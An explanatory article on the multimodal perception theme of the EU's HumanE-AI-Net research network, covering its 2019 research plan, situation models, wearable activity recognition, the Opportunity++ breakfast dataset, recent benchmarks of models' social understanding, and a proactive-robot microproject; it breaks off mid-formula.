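# Multimodal perception and modelling of humans in the HumanE-AI-Net research network

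## What was HumanE-AI-Net, and what remains of it in 2026?

Multimodal Perception and Modelling was one of five research themes of HumanE-AI-Net, a network of European AI research centres that the European Union funded from September 2020 to August 2024. Researchers in the theme wanted AI systems to work out what people are doing, feeling and intending, and in what situation, by using video, sound, body-worn sensors and language at once. The wider network's work ranged from machine learning methods to law. In *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, a closing article on CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of research projects, the network's coordinator, Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), compared the kind of AI it wanted to develop to a "cognitive exoskeleton" that lets people do better what they already want to do.

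### Modalities and sensor fusion

A modality is one kind of signal about a person or a scene, such as motion, sound or video. Multimodal perception means interpreting a person from several modalities together. Engineers at the University of Sussex, in a project separate from HumanE-AI-Net, set out to find the smallest set of wearable devices that can reliably recognise grooming activities such as brushing teeth, washing hands and combing hair. A motion sensor on the wrist helps, but brushing teeth and combing hair produce fairly similar signals because both involve repetitive movements with the hand near the head. A microphone would pick up running water, which rules out most combing but doesn't distinguish brushing teeth from washing hands. A camera would settle most cases, but few people would accept one in the bathroom.

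Sensor fusion combines the output of several sensors into one estimate. There are two basic ways to do it. An engineer can feed raw motion and sound data into a single model, which may then learn that the scraping noise of a toothbrush matches the rhythm of the wrist's movement. This requires recordings in which the two signals are closely synchronized. Alternatively, the engineer can use a separate model for each sensor and combine only the models' estimates.

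Some invented numbers show how the second way works. Suppose the motion model gives tooth-brushing a probability of 50%, combing 40% and hand-washing 10%, while the sound model gives 45%, 5% and 50%. If the three activities are equally likely to begin with, and the two sensors' errors are unrelated, the combined probability of each activity is proportional to the product of its two separate probabilities:

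P(activity | motion, sound) ∝ P(activity | motion) × P(activity | sound)

The products are 0.225, 0.02 and 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, they give probabilities of about 76% for tooth-brushing, 7% for combing and 17% for hand-washing. The motion model alone was at even odds, and the sound model alone would have picked hand-washing. This gain depends on the assumption that the two sensors' errors are independent. If the same thing confuses both sensors, multiplying their outputs makes the estimate overconfident.

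### From a flagship plan to a network

HumanE-AI-Net grew out of a preparatory project, HumanE AI, which ran from January to December 2019. According to CORDIS's *Europe’s humane vision for artificial intelligence*, HumanE AI had 35 partners from 17 countries, including four large companies. The EU funded it as a "coordination and support action", a type of grant for planning and organising research. The partners had to draft a research agenda and find scientific, industrial and political support for it.

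The grant came from the EU's Flagships programme, which funds very large research initiatives. The community had originally formed to create a flagship of its own, according to *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019). James Crowley, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, wrote most of that plan in autumn 2019, drawing on workshops in Berlin, Brussels and The Hague. The plan already contains the perception theme, with its scientific goals, and the working method that the network later adopted.

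The funding that followed came from a more modest call for proposals, ICT-48-2020 ("Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centers"), within the EU's research programme Horizon 2020. The same call also funded three sister networks, AI4Media, ELISE and TAILOR. ISIR, the robotics institute at Sorbonne University in Paris, reports that all four networks and another consortium, VISION, set up a shared doctoral academy for AI. *European research project funded* (Roggen, 2020) announced in April 2020 that HumanE-AI-Net had won its funding. The Commission signed the grant in June, and work began on 1 September.

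DFKI's *HumanE-AI-Net* lists 53 partners from 21 countries. Most are universities and public research institutes, but they also include large companies such as Airbus, Philips, SAP, Telefónica, Volkswagen, the bank ING and the insurer Generali. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants because it includes affiliated organisations that worked on the project without signing the grant agreement.

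The EU contributed €11,996,875 of the project's total cost of €12,135,769, according to the fact box in CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, the Polish edition of the closing article. Divided among 53 partners, the EU money averages about €226,000 each for the whole project, or less than €60,000 a year, and it had to cover events, teaching and administration as well as research. Shares will have differed, but few groups can have run a large research programme on this grant alone.

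The partners organised their work under five themes, listed in *HumaneAI* by fortiss, a research institute in Munich: machine learning and planning that keep people involved, multimodal perception and modelling, collaboration between people and AI, AI in society, and the ethical and legal side of responsible AI. Each theme was a "work package", the EU term for a part of a project with its own tasks and leaders. The Wearable Technologies Lab at the University of Sussex worked mainly in the perception package, which the university's *HumanE AI Net* calls "Multi-modal perception and learning". The lab's tasks were to bring together datasets on human activity, organise competitions on them, and look for ways to assess the ethics of this sort of research.

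HumanE-AI-Net closed on 31 August 2024, the date that both CORDIS and fortiss give. It was originally planned to last three years, and some pages still show the earlier end date. The Sussex page gives 2020–2023, and AI-on-Demand's *HumanE-AI-Net*, the project's entry on a European platform for sharing AI research, gives 31 August 2023. The Sussex page lists the same budget of €12 million alongside the earlier dates, so the extra year probably brought no more money.

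### How microprojects worked

HumanE-AI-Net did much of its research in microprojects, in which researchers from a few partners worked together for some months on one specific problem and had to produce something concrete. By contrast, the grant agreement for an EU-funded research project usually fixes its tasks for several years.

Crowley and Lukowicz gave two main reasons for this design. First, small groups could take up a problem or an opportunity when it appeared, without waiting for the next multi-year funding cycle. Second, a network of this kind had too little money to pay for its members' core research, so they proposed to spend it on gaps between the specialities of different centres, where no single centre was likely to do the work by itself.

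Under the proposed procedure, each work package would set aside some money for microprojects. Researchers would submit a short internal proposal, and the work package would select projects based on their quality and fit with its research agenda. A small group from several centres would then work in one place for a limited time. Each microproject had to produce a tangible result: a publication, a dataset, a set of software tools, a demonstrator, or the integration of a tool into AI4EU, as the European sharing platform was then known. Microprojects could also span two work packages or include partners from outside the network.

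According to ISIR, a microproject had two to five partners and lasted one to six months. One of the institute's own was about robots that offer people useful information without being asked. Sorbonne University brought experience in intention recognition, which means inferring the goal behind a person's behaviour before the person reaches it, and Örebro University in Sweden brought experience with robots that act on their own initiative. The third participant was SoftBank Robotics Europe, a company outside the network's 53 partners. The researchers planned a system that would first estimate what the person was trying to do, then work out what information the person and the robot each had about the likely outcome, and finally choose whether and how the robot should speak up. Because perception was only the first step, a project like this could fit under the interaction theme just as well as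 under perception.

Any single theme is hard to judge. The progress summary in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, for example, covers the network as a whole and does not show how much of the research concerned the perception of people. It reports well over 1,000 participants at the online events of the first 18 months, and refers readers to the project website and the European sharing platform for the first results of the microprojects.

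The summary also covers only those first 18 months, less than half of the project's life. CORDIS filed it under the period from March 2022 to August 2023, but the text describes a seminar in June 2022 as upcoming, so it must have been written before then. For the full four years, CORDIS's closing article credits the network with "an impressive number of publications" but gives no total. The practical results it highlights are an augmented reality system for surgeons removing pancreatic tumours, a method for analysing air quality, tools against bias and disinformation on social media, and chatbots to help migrants deal with bureaucracy. None of these involves recognising what a person is doing or feeling. The closing statement from fortiss, *Shaping the digital future with "AI Made in Europe"*, has one sentence on multimodal perception, which describes general progress and gives no example.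 To find out what the theme produced, readers have to go to individual microprojects and papers.

### What is left in 2026

The main archive for those microprojects is the AI-on-Demand platform, where the network's entry links to a collection of "research bundles". A bundle gathers all the tangible outputs of one small project, such as code, data and tutorials, which makes it more useful than a list of papers to someone trying to reuse a dataset or check a finding. AI-on-Demand's *Publishing your results as a Research Bundle* uses a HumanE-AI-Net microproject as its example and tells researchers to include actual results, not just plans.

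The archive depends on AI-on-Demand, a platform that has passed from one temporary project to another. The European Commission traces it back to AI4EU, which started in 2019. A later project, AI4Europe, developed it from 2022, mainly for research. When AI4Europe ended in 2025, the whole platform went to DeployAI, a project focused on industry, according to CKIR, a DeployAI partner and research centre at Aalto University in Finland. This may not harm the old bundles, but the people now in charge of them have different priorities from those who collected them, and the network that might have corrected or updated them no longer has a budget. The end date in the network's entry is already wrong by a year.

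The network's teaching left a more durable record. In 2021 it hosted the Advanced Course on AI, a recurring European course, for 60 students in Berlin and 50 online. Network members gave more than half of the lectures. Springer published the lectures in 2023 as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

The network's annual conference, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), has also outlasted the grant. The network launched it with the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre and first held it in 2022. Lukowicz reasoned that scientific communities form around the places where people publish and meet, so a conference would keep the field together after the project ended. So far this has worked. The third edition took place in Malmö in June 2024, two months before the funding stopped. The organisers scheduled the fourth for Pisa in June 2025, and the 2026 edition went to Brussels.

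Tucker and Lorig (2024), introducing the Malmö proceedings, describe HHAI's focus as AI systems that cooperate with people and amplify human intelligence. Perception is not the conference's main subject, but it has a place there. The 2026 programme included a half-day workshop on 7 July, *Social & Embodied Intelligence for Multimodal Human-AI Interaction*, whose call for papers reads much like an updated version of the theme. It covered recognising emotions from several signals, analysing social signals such as gestures and facial expressions, and modelling people's intentions in real-world settings, as well as talking avatars and other systems that generate such behaviour. The workshop had only two invited talks and an hour for papers. The organisers' contact addresses are all at the University of Oulu in Finland, which was never a partner in HumanE-AI-Net. This suggests that people outside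 the original network now use the conference to work on the subject, which is mildly encouraging.

The last item is the *Handbook of Human-AI Collaboration*, an open access Springer volume edited by Chetouani, Lukowicz and Nowak. In January 2025 the project team was still working to publish it and hoped it would become a reference for practitioners. It may not be out yet, since a bookseller's listing gives no publication date and has "under preparation" in place of Lukowicz's biography. The third of its eight planned sections covers multimodal foundation models, including their problems with perception. Foundation models are large AI models trained on very broad data and usable for many tasks; the best-known are the large language models behind today's chatbots. The editors have built nearly the whole book around these models, although the term dates only from 2021, two years after Crowley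 and Lukowicz wrote their plan.

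## What did the theme want machines to perceive about people?

The researchers wanted machines to perceive people's actions, attention, emotions, language and interactions, as well as their surroundings. "Perception and modeling are inseparable," Crowley and Lukowicz wrote in the 2019 research plan, because perceiving something means connecting sensory input to a model one already has. They argued that better sensors alone would therefore not be enough.

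Their practical reason was that the same action can mean different things in different contexts. Someone who raises a hand in a meeting probably wants to speak, while the same movement in the street is more likely a greeting. People tell the two apart from small cues in behaviour and from what they know about meetings and streets. Crowley and Lukowicz thought that computers perceived poorly because they couldn't acquire and use this background knowledge. There is far too much of it for programmers to write down, so machines would have to learn it automatically.

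The work package description on the University of Sussex page lists similar goals and adds that systems should react to people in real time. The partners also wanted the systems to reason about space and time, predict recurring events and the consequences of actions, and put what they perceive into words so that they could communicate with people and learn from them.

Crowley and Lukowicz divided the research into six lines of work. The first was learning models that would combine vision, sound and readings from sensors in the surroundings into a structured description of objects, materials, places and processes. A model of a kitchen, for example, might include the position of the sink, the sound of its tap and the fact that people wash dishes there. If a microphone picked up running water, the system could connect the sound to the sink even if someone blocked the camera's view.

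### Situation models and narratives

The next line of work aimed to describe actions as part of a task. Action recognition systems in 2019 mostly detected characteristic movements and changes in the scene. Such a system might correctly detect that someone is pouring without estimating why or what will happen next. Crowley and Lukowicz proposed adding a situation model, an idea they took from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. A situation here is the state of all the relevant objects at one moment, and an activity is a series of changes from one situation to the next.

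A person frying onions, for example, starts with an empty pan, a closed oil bottle and the hob off. As the person opens the bottle, pours the oil and turns on the hob, the model changes the bottle's state to open, the pan's to containing oil and the hob's to on. At every step, the current situation narrows down what is likely to happen next and which objects are worth looking for. Crowley and Lukowicz expected this to reduce both the errors in recognising actions and the computation required.

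An illustrative calculation shows how context can change a conclusion. A camera records someone pouring from an unlabelled bottle, and the liquid could be cooking oil or detergent. The image alone fits detergent slightly better: its likelihood is 0.55 if the liquid is detergent and 0.45 if it is oil. But the situation model indicates that the person is cooking, and in that context oil is nine times as probable as detergent before anyone looks at the image. To combine the two, the system multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods:

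odds of oil = (9 / 1) × (0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 7.4

probability of oil = 7.4 / (7.4 + 1) ≈ 0.88

The system now estimates an 88% probability of oil, although the image by itself pointed the other way.

The same calculation can go badly wrong if the person has finished cooking and started to wash the pan, but the model has missed the change. The system still puts oil at 88%. With the right context, and prior odds of nine to one for detergent, it would have put detergent at about 92%. A clearer image might not help, since it would have to favour detergent by more than nine to one to outweigh the mistaken context. The error can also affect how the system interprets the next action, because the model now records oil in the pan.

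One remedy is to treat the context as uncertain too. If the system gives cooking a probability of 70% and washing up 30%, the prior probability of oil drops from 90% to 66%, and the final estimate is only about 61%, which is low enough to justify a second look.

Crowley and Lukowicz wanted systems to use situation models to produce stories, which would describe an action and how and why the person performed it. For example, a system could report that a woman is pouring oil because she is about to fry onions. They used "narrative" for a broader account that links such a story to causes and consequences. A narrative can include events that no sensor recorded, such as what happened before the camera was on or what would happen if the woman forgot the pan. A language generator could then turn the narrative into an explanation for someone working with the system.

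### Attention, emotions and social rules

A third line of work concerned people's awareness, emotions and attitudes. People can notice and remember only so much at once, so a system that tracks what someone is aware of could better predict what they will manage to do and what it needs to explain. Crowley and Lukowicz proposed to estimate awareness from gaze, head and body position, interjections and speech. For emotions, they listed fleeting facial expressions, heart rate, posture, self-touch and tone of voice, although researchers disagree about how much such signs reveal. They expected attitudes to show in what people say and in patterns of reaction. Crowley and Lukowicz noted that AI researchers had done little work on intentions and attitudes, and had few results from real-time use in real settings.

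For social interaction, the researchers wanted machines to pick up social signals, the mostly nonverbal cues that people give each other, and to acquire "social common sense". One example was a health system that recommends a walk just as the whole family is coming to the table for dinner. Such a system could measure the user's activity perfectly and still give bad advice. They proposed to train systems to recognise which behaviour is appropriate in which situation, using the implicit feedback people give when they interact.

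They suggested storing this knowledge as a graph of situations. Each point in the graph would hold the words and nonverbal cues that identify a situation, along with suitable responses, and would link to the situations that can follow. In a greeting, for instance, two people approach each other, make eye contact and say hello, then either start a conversation or walk on. A familiar kind of interaction is a path through the graph. The system would start with a few stereotyped situations and add new ones from experience. Crowley and Lukowicz wrote only that this "may be possible", and considered finding an adequate way to represent social situations a key challenge.

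They also wanted systems to share knowledge with people and with each other. People learn much of what they regard as common sense from others' accounts rather than their own experience. A machine would therefore have to understand others' narratives, produce its own and combine the two. For example, a care robot could learn from another robot's account that a patient gets anxious when approached from behind, so it would not have to frighten the patient to find out. The last line of work looked at ways to work around the shortage of labelled training data.

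### How close are machines to these goals in 2026?

Machines have improved a lot, at least on recorded video. In 2023, researchers introduced EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos that each last about three minutes. The large models in the original evaluation answered fewer than 33% correctly, compared with about 76% for people, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026).

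By October 2026, the best model matched people's overall score on a broad test of social understanding. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 multimodal models on 1,000 questions about 630 recorded social episodes. The questions cover what people are doing, feeling and needing, and when and how someone should respond to them. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, averaging 85.7% across eight kinds of question. Five people who answered a random sample of 300 questions scored 84.8% on the same measure.

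This impressive result overstates how well the models perceive people. Hu and colleagues also gave two smaller models only the text of the questions and answer options, and the models still scored 64% and 57%. Adding the video and a transcript of the speech raised the scores to 77% and 70%. So a model can answer many of the questions correctly using general knowledge of how people behave and clues in the wording.

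The choice of questions may also have made the test less ambiguous than real social life. Five researchers with psychology backgrounds reviewed every question, and Hu and colleagues kept only those that all five approved. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong answers in the key, but it probably removes many cases in which reasonable people would disagree. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) argues that such disagreement is part of the subject. Rapport or tension between two people has no single correct label, and the people involved may see it differently from an onlooker.

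The models' clearest weakness was in judging whether to respond now, wait or stay out of it. The best model got 66.7% of these timing questions right, compared with 79.4% for people on the sample they answered. Across all the models, about half of the correct timing answers came with explanations that the cues in the video supported only weakly or contradicted, compared with 8% of other correct single-choice answers. Hu and colleagues used recordings and did not test live conversation, which would be harder, so their results are limited evidence about the real-time reactions that the network's partners wanted.

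Models recognise intentions fairly well, but many have more trouble with the causes and consequences that narratives were supposed to capture. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SocialReasonBench* with clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices lead to different storylines. Unlike ordinary film, the game shows what would have happened after a different choice. They replaced the characters' names so that models could not simply rely on training data about the game. Gemini 3 Pro recognised intentions in 84% of cases, compared with 93% for people. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, the model scored 62% and people scored 88%.

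There were only 50 of these what-if questions. The drop from basic social questions to causal ones was statistically significant for six of the eight models, but not for Gemini 3 Pro. Huang and colleagues also muted the clips, which lowered Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy by about 6%, with the largest losses on questions about causes and emotions. This supports using several modalities, because someone with a friendly posture can be making a threat that is only detectable from the sound.

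Models also make many mistakes about everyday activities. For *EgoTools*, Tian, Kim and colleagues (2026) used head-mounted cameras to film people using tools in kitchens, workshops, laboratories and other places, and wrote 1,000 questions with eight options each. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% overall, but only 51.7% on directly visible facts, such as which tool someone is using, what state an object is in or how many there are. It did better on the other questions, including those about why people choose a tool and how a task proceeds.

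That is nearly the reverse of the problem Crowley and Lukowicz described. They thought machines lacked the background knowledge to make sense of what they saw, whereas this model had a fair amount of knowledge but missed details in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may see better. But *EgoActionBench* (2026), published in November, found that current models are still much worse than people at describing each action in a first-person video, including its timing and which hand the person used.

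### Has pretraining replaced situation models?

General pretraining has largely replaced hand-designed sources of background knowledge. In this first, broad stage of training, a foundation model learns that cooks pour oil into pans and that families don't like interruptions at dinner. Crowley and Lukowicz had asked for such knowledge to be acquired automatically, and now it is, though not through the situation graph they had sketched. The models that Hu and colleagues tested are general-purpose ones that didn't need a hand-built model of social situations.

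But general knowledge doesn't include what has already happened in a particular kitchen or what the person there prefers. Hu and colleagues tried 40 questions that depend on earlier exchanges. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 42.5% right without the history, 82.5% with it, and 45% with someone else's history. The model needed the right context, much as in the bottle example, but could use it without a formal situation model.

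In *Graph it first! Enabling Reasoning on Long-form Egocentric Videos through Scene Graphs*, Taluzzi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to write the context down in a structured form. They had Gemini Flash 2.0 turn long kitchen videos into scene graphs, which list objects, their positions and relations, and the actions that involve them. The model updated the graph after each minute of video. Taluzzi and colleagues then asked 1,250 five-option multiple-choice questions and compared answers based on the video with answers based on the graph.

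The graphs raised Gemini's average from 39.5% to 42.7%. They helped most with recipes, where accuracy rose from 52% to 62%, but accuracy on short actions fell from 46% to 38% because the graphs left out visual detail. Another model, InternVL3-14B, gained 5.6 points overall. Ordinary written summaries of the video gave Gemini no real advantage over the video itself, which suggests that the graphs' structure contributed to the gains.

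The gains are modest, and Gemini Flash 2.0 is an old model that could process only a fraction of a long video's frames, so a newer model might need the graph less. Still, Gemini reached 59.5% when it worked from detailed descriptions written by people. A good record of events clearly helps, and the weak point in this experiment was the machine's ability to produce one.

Language models can also track what each person in a story knows, which is close to the awareness that Crowley and Lukowicz wanted to model. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite stories as a step-by-step record of the surroundings and of each character's observations, actions and mental states. Other models then answered questions using both the story and the record. A typical question is where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. The record improved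 results in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. On one set of such stories, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 from 83.5% to 93.2%, correcting 69 errors and introducing 10. These tests used only text, so a system working from video would first have to perceive who saw what.

Researchers still use explicit situation models, but a pretrained model can now generate them. Some researchers also train networks specifically to update these models. *Learning to Evolve Scenes* (2026) presents a network that predicts how an activity will change a scene graph, which is very close to the state transitions in the 2019 plan.

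Researchers still write rules by hand too, mainly where they need to check exactly what an action has achieved. In *Ego2World*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of people cooking into simulated kitchens. They wrote rules for what each of 155 types of action requires and changes, and kept the true state of the kitchen separate from what an AI agent had found out about it. In one task, the agent had to pour squash into a glass. It succeeded when it kept its record of the kitchen between steps. When the researchers reset the record after each group of actions, the agent tried and failed to pick up the squash, and never poured it.

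Across 51 tasks, keeping the record raised the share of valid actions by about 4 percentage points and cut the agent's requests for another look at the scene by 90%. Cheng and colleagues found no clear increase in the number of tasks the agent completed.

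## What research did the theme produce?

The clearest results are a public dataset of people making breakfast, a survey of activity recognition with wearable sensors, and a program that helps a robot decide when to offer help. The researchers behind all three acknowledged the network's EU grant, number 952026. A study counts as part of HumanE-AI-Net if its researchers acknowledged that grant or the network listed it as a microproject. It belongs to the perception theme if it is about perceiving or modelling people.

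This rule excludes some relevant research. For example, *Worker Activity Recognition in Manufacturing Line Using Near-body Electric Field* (2023) is a DFKI study on this subject, but another EU project, STAR, and a German foundation funded it. The rule can also overstate the network's contribution, because many papers have several funders. HumanE-AI-Net supported only two of the survey's five authors, and only in part.

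The three results are a small sample. Across all its themes, the network started nearly 70 microprojects and produced 82 publications in its first 18 months, according to CORDIS. ISIR describes plans for two more microprojects that involved modelling people, though both could just as well count as research on interaction. One, with the Athena Research Center in Greece, would study robots that adapt to how each person gives feedback, since some people praise correct actions while others only object to wrong ones. The other, with Aalto University, would predict how individuals search a screen, so that software could rearrange its menus without confusing them.

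### How activity recognition works

Human activity recognition means identifying what a person is doing from sensor data. *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* (Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey that the network partly funded, describes the traditional method in five steps. Engineers record the data, clean up the signal, cut it into short windows, calculate features of each window, and then classify each window as an activity.

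Suppose a wristband measures acceleration in three directions, 50 times a second. A two-second window then contains 100 readings for each direction, or 300 numbers. A much shorter window might capture only part of a movement, while a much longer one might mix two activities.

The engineer reduces these numbers to a few features, such as the mean and variance in each direction. For readings x₁ to xₙ, these are:

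mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

variance = ((x₁ − mean)² + … + (xₙ − mean)²) / n

The mean depends largely on the wrist's tilt relative to gravity, and the variance on how vigorously the wrist moves. Brushing teeth and holding a phone to the ear may produce similar means, but brushing will produce a much higher variance.

A classifier then compares the features with those of labelled examples. A simple classifier finds the most similar examples and picks their most common label. Classifiers also need a "null" class for everything that isn't an activity of interest. With several sensors, the engineer can combine the data before classification (early fusion) or the results after it (late fusion).

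Deep learning merges the last two steps, so that a neural network learns its own features. This saves a lot of trial and error but requires more labelled data.

Engineers often let the windows overlap, which can make a system look better than it is. Neighbouring windows share many readings, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the system is partly tested on readings it was trained on. Testing on people who do not appear in the training data is safer.

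### The Opportunity++ dataset

In *Opportunity++* (2021), Ciliberto, Fortes Rey and colleagues published recordings of four people going through a morning routine in a room set up as a kitchen. In five free runs, each person got up from a deckchair, took a short walk, made coffee and a sandwich, had breakfast and tidied up, doing each step however they liked. Each person also did one drill, in which they repeated 20 times a fixed sequence that included opening and closing the fridge, dishwasher, drawers and doors.

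The sensors produced 242 channels, where a channel is a single stream of readings, such as acceleration in one direction.

| Location | Sensors | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 7 inertial measurement units, 12 accelerometers, 4 location tags | 145 |
| 12 objects, including a cup, a knife and a salami | Acceleration and rotation sensors | 60 |
| Room and furniture | 13 switches, 8 accelerometers | 37 |

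The dataset has over 24,000 annotations on several parallel tracks. For example, the labels for one moment might show that a person is preparing a sandwich, standing, and cutting with the right hand. The 12,242 labelled single-hand actions last about 0.9 seconds on average, while the 122 high-level activities average about 2.4 minutes. Researchers can test whether a system recognises both small movements and the task they belong to, which was a goal of the 2019 research plan.

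Ciliberto and colleagues report 19.75 hours of annotated sensor data, but the recordings are much shorter, because this total is roughly the sum of the labelled time on all the tracks, which overlap. Labels for standing, walking, sitting and lying cover 6 hours, and a person is nearly always doing one of these, so the recordings are probably not much longer than that.

The sensor data came from OPPORTUNITY, an older dataset that researchers had used in a 2010 competition and released publicly in 2012. It had since become a standard test for activity recognition. Ciliberto and colleagues added pose tracking and the previously unreleased video, with faces pixelated. This fitted the University of Sussex lab's work on datasets for the network.

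The researchers tracked poses with OpenPose, which estimates the positions of 25 body points, such as the elbows and big toes, for every person in a frame. OpenPose did not follow people from one frame to the next, and bystanders sometimes walked into view. Only the participants wore a blue jacket, so the researchers' software labelled a person as the participant if more than half of the area around their arms was blue. In less clear cases, it also checked whether the neck and hips were within 10 pixels of those of a confidently identified participant. This method is sensible for one dataset, but it wouldn't work in an ordinary home.

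The additions make the dataset useful for research on sensor fusion. For example, a system could rely on wearable sensors when something blocks the camera, or use the video to fill gaps when a wireless sensor loses data. Researchers can't test this with most video datasets, which have no wearable sensor data.

The main limitation is that the data come from only four people in one kitchen. Researchers can train a system on three participants and test it on the fourth in only four ways, so one unusual person can change the average a lot. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well the system would work in another kitchen.

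The drill may also make the task look easier than it is. Most researchers use a set of 17 actions, such as opening the fridge or drinking. Each repetition of the drill contains about 19 instances of these actions, so four people repeating it 20 times each would produce about 1,520 of the 2,551 labelled examples. Unless researchers leave the drill out of their tests, a good score could largely reflect performance on scripted movements.

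### What labels cost, and how to need fewer

Ciliberto and colleagues report that annotating a 30-minute video took 7 to 10 hours. At that rate, six hours of recordings would take about 84 to 120 hours. In the 2019 plan, Crowley and Lukowicz cite a higher figure of up to 10 hours for 10 minutes of video when the labels have to be very detailed. Six hours of recordings would then take up to 360 hours. They credit the 10-hour figure to a 2010 paper by Roggen, probably the one that introduced OPPORTUNITY, so the two estimates may well describe similar work.

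Collecting data about people has other difficulties besides cost. People may behave less naturally in front of a camera, and nobody can list in advance every interesting situation that a long recording will contain. A system that interacts with people also changes their behaviour, and a fixed dataset cannot capture that change.

Crowley and Lukowicz proposed three remedies. The most ambitious was to convert existing datasets, including online videos, into simulated data for other sensors. Software first estimates the position of each joint over time. It can then work out what a motion sensor attached to, say, the wrist would have measured. If p is the wrist's position in successive frames and Δt is the time between them, the acceleration is approximately:

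a = (p_next − 2 × p_now + p_previous) / Δt²

The software also has to account for gravity and the sensor's orientation. A one-centimetre error in the current position changes the estimated acceleration by 2 m/s² at 10 frames a second, about a fifth of gravity, and by 18 m/s² at 30 frames a second. The software therefore has to smooth the movement, which can remove real detail. Some researchers avoid this calculation by training a network to predict the sensor signal from the video. Opportunity++ is useful for checking such predictions because it contains both video and sensor signals.

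Haresamudram and colleagues describe a newer approach, IMUGPT, that doesn't need video. ChatGPT writes descriptions of an activity, a second model turns them into three-dimensional movements, and a simulator calculates the sensor readings. Recognition systems trained only on this simulated data did slightly worse than those trained on real data, but combining the two worked better. The method still needs a few minutes of real recordings to adjust the simulated signals.

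The next remedy is crowdsourcing, which means paying or asking many people to label the data. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted AI to find the relevant parts of a recording, and they wanted researchers to check how well annotators agree. Haresamudram and colleagues are much more pessimistic about crowdsourcing labels for motion-sensor data, because even experts can struggle to tell squats from walking in a motion signal, whereas anyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

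I think these positions are compatible, because Crowley and Lukowicz were thinking of annotators who can watch a video. But crowdsourcing then works best where there is a camera, and people use wearable sensors partly to avoid needing a camera. Annotators can also disagree about when an action begins and ends. If two annotators differ by a quarter of a second at each end of a 0.9-second action, they disagree about more than half its length.

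The last remedy was to ask users, preferably when the answer would be informative and the question not too annoying. If a system considers cooking and washing up equally likely, a correct answer provides one bit of information. If it is already 95% sure that the user is cooking, the expected gain is only about 0.29 bits. But the system may be most uncertain when the user is busy, for example kneading dough. Crowley and Lukowicz considered the timing of these questions a primary challenge.

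### Why has progress with wearable sensors been slow?

After about thirty years of research, smartwatches can count steps and recognise workouts, but Haresamudram and colleagues found that performance on difficult tests had stagnated. Their main example was the OPPORTUNITY competition, where they saw little progress in more than a decade.

They mainly blamed the shortage of labels. Typical labelled datasets contain a few dozen hours at most, from a few people. They also argued that the usual deep learning methods are less suited to motion data than to images. In a photograph, nearby pixels form edges, which form parts of objects. Researchers can arrange sensor readings as an image, but the resulting patterns often have little to do with the activity, and similar sensors can produce quite different patterns.

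A motion signal may not contain enough information to identify an activity. If two activities produce nearly the same movement, more labels won't help much, and the system needs another modality or some knowledge of the context.

Researchers have made the most progress on the label shortage, by using unlabelled data. The UK Biobank health study, for instance, recorded the wrist movements of about 90,000 people. One method trains a network to reconstruct hidden readings, typically 10% of the time steps in a window. The network learns what human movement usually looks like, and then needs far fewer labelled examples to learn specific activities. Haresamudram and colleagues report that such methods often match or beat networks trained only on labelled data.

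They hoped that foundation models would "finally solve the problem" by adding knowledge of the world. A language model can list many ways of doing a jumping jack and estimate what someone in a gym will do next. In one smart-home experiment they describe, researchers turned sensor events such as "near stove" and "microwave on" into text and had a language model choose the activity. The model did almost as well as a system trained on labelled sensor data.

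This is harder with a wristband, because a series of accelerations has no obvious description in words. Models that connect motion signals with language often do poorly on new datasets, where the sensors differ. Most datasets also provide only short labels such as "walking", which give a model little to learn from.

Results from 2025 and 2026 support part of this hope. General-purpose models now have much of the everyday knowledge that activity recognition lacked, but Tian and colleagues found that they still miss visible details, such as which tool someone is using. Opportunity++ has thousands of labels for such details, including the object in each hand. General-purpose models could probably draft labels like "preparing a sandwich", but people would still have to check the finer ones carefully.

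Researchers also continue to build the kind of dataset recommended in the survey. In *Hierarchical and Multimodal Data for Daily Activity Understanding* (2025), Kaviani, Yarici and colleagues released multi-sensor recordings of unscripted daily activities, labelled at several levels of detail. They tested the sensors separately and together for recognising activities, locating them in time and anticipating the next action. *HARENA* (2026) is a "living" benchmark for activity recognition on devices with limited computing power.

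### A robot that offers help without being asked

The third result came from the microproject on proactive robots by Sorbonne University, Örebro University and SoftBank Robotics. Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues (2022) built most of the system the partners had planned and described it in *Two ways to make your robot proactive*. The system infers the person's goal and chooses how to help. It predicts how the situation will develop instead of modelling what the person knows, which the team left for future research.

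One part of the system infers intentions. The researchers gave it four possible goals, each with a list of conditions:

- **Hiking:** backpack, compass, water bottle, and being outside.
- **Going for a stroll:** hat, dog, walking stick, and being outside.
- **Watching TV:** water bottle, sugar, tea and remote control.
- **Reading:** glasses, book, tea and sugar.

The system calculates the shortest plan for reaching each goal from the current situation and selects the goal with the fewest remaining actions. At first, every goal is four actions away, so the system doesn't select one. When the person picks up the backpack, hiking is three actions away, and the system infers that the person wants to go hiking. The robot can then do the next action itself, such as fetching the water bottle.

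This rule is easy to understand, but it assumes that people act efficiently towards one of the known goals. If the person had picked up the water bottle first, hiking and watching TV would have tied. If they had moved the backpack just to tidy up, the robot would have started packing for a hike.

The other part of the system looks two steps ahead and asks whether the robot could prevent something bad. The researchers gave each situation a desirability between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the value of an opportunity to act is:

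opportunity = min(1 − desirability now, benefit of acting)

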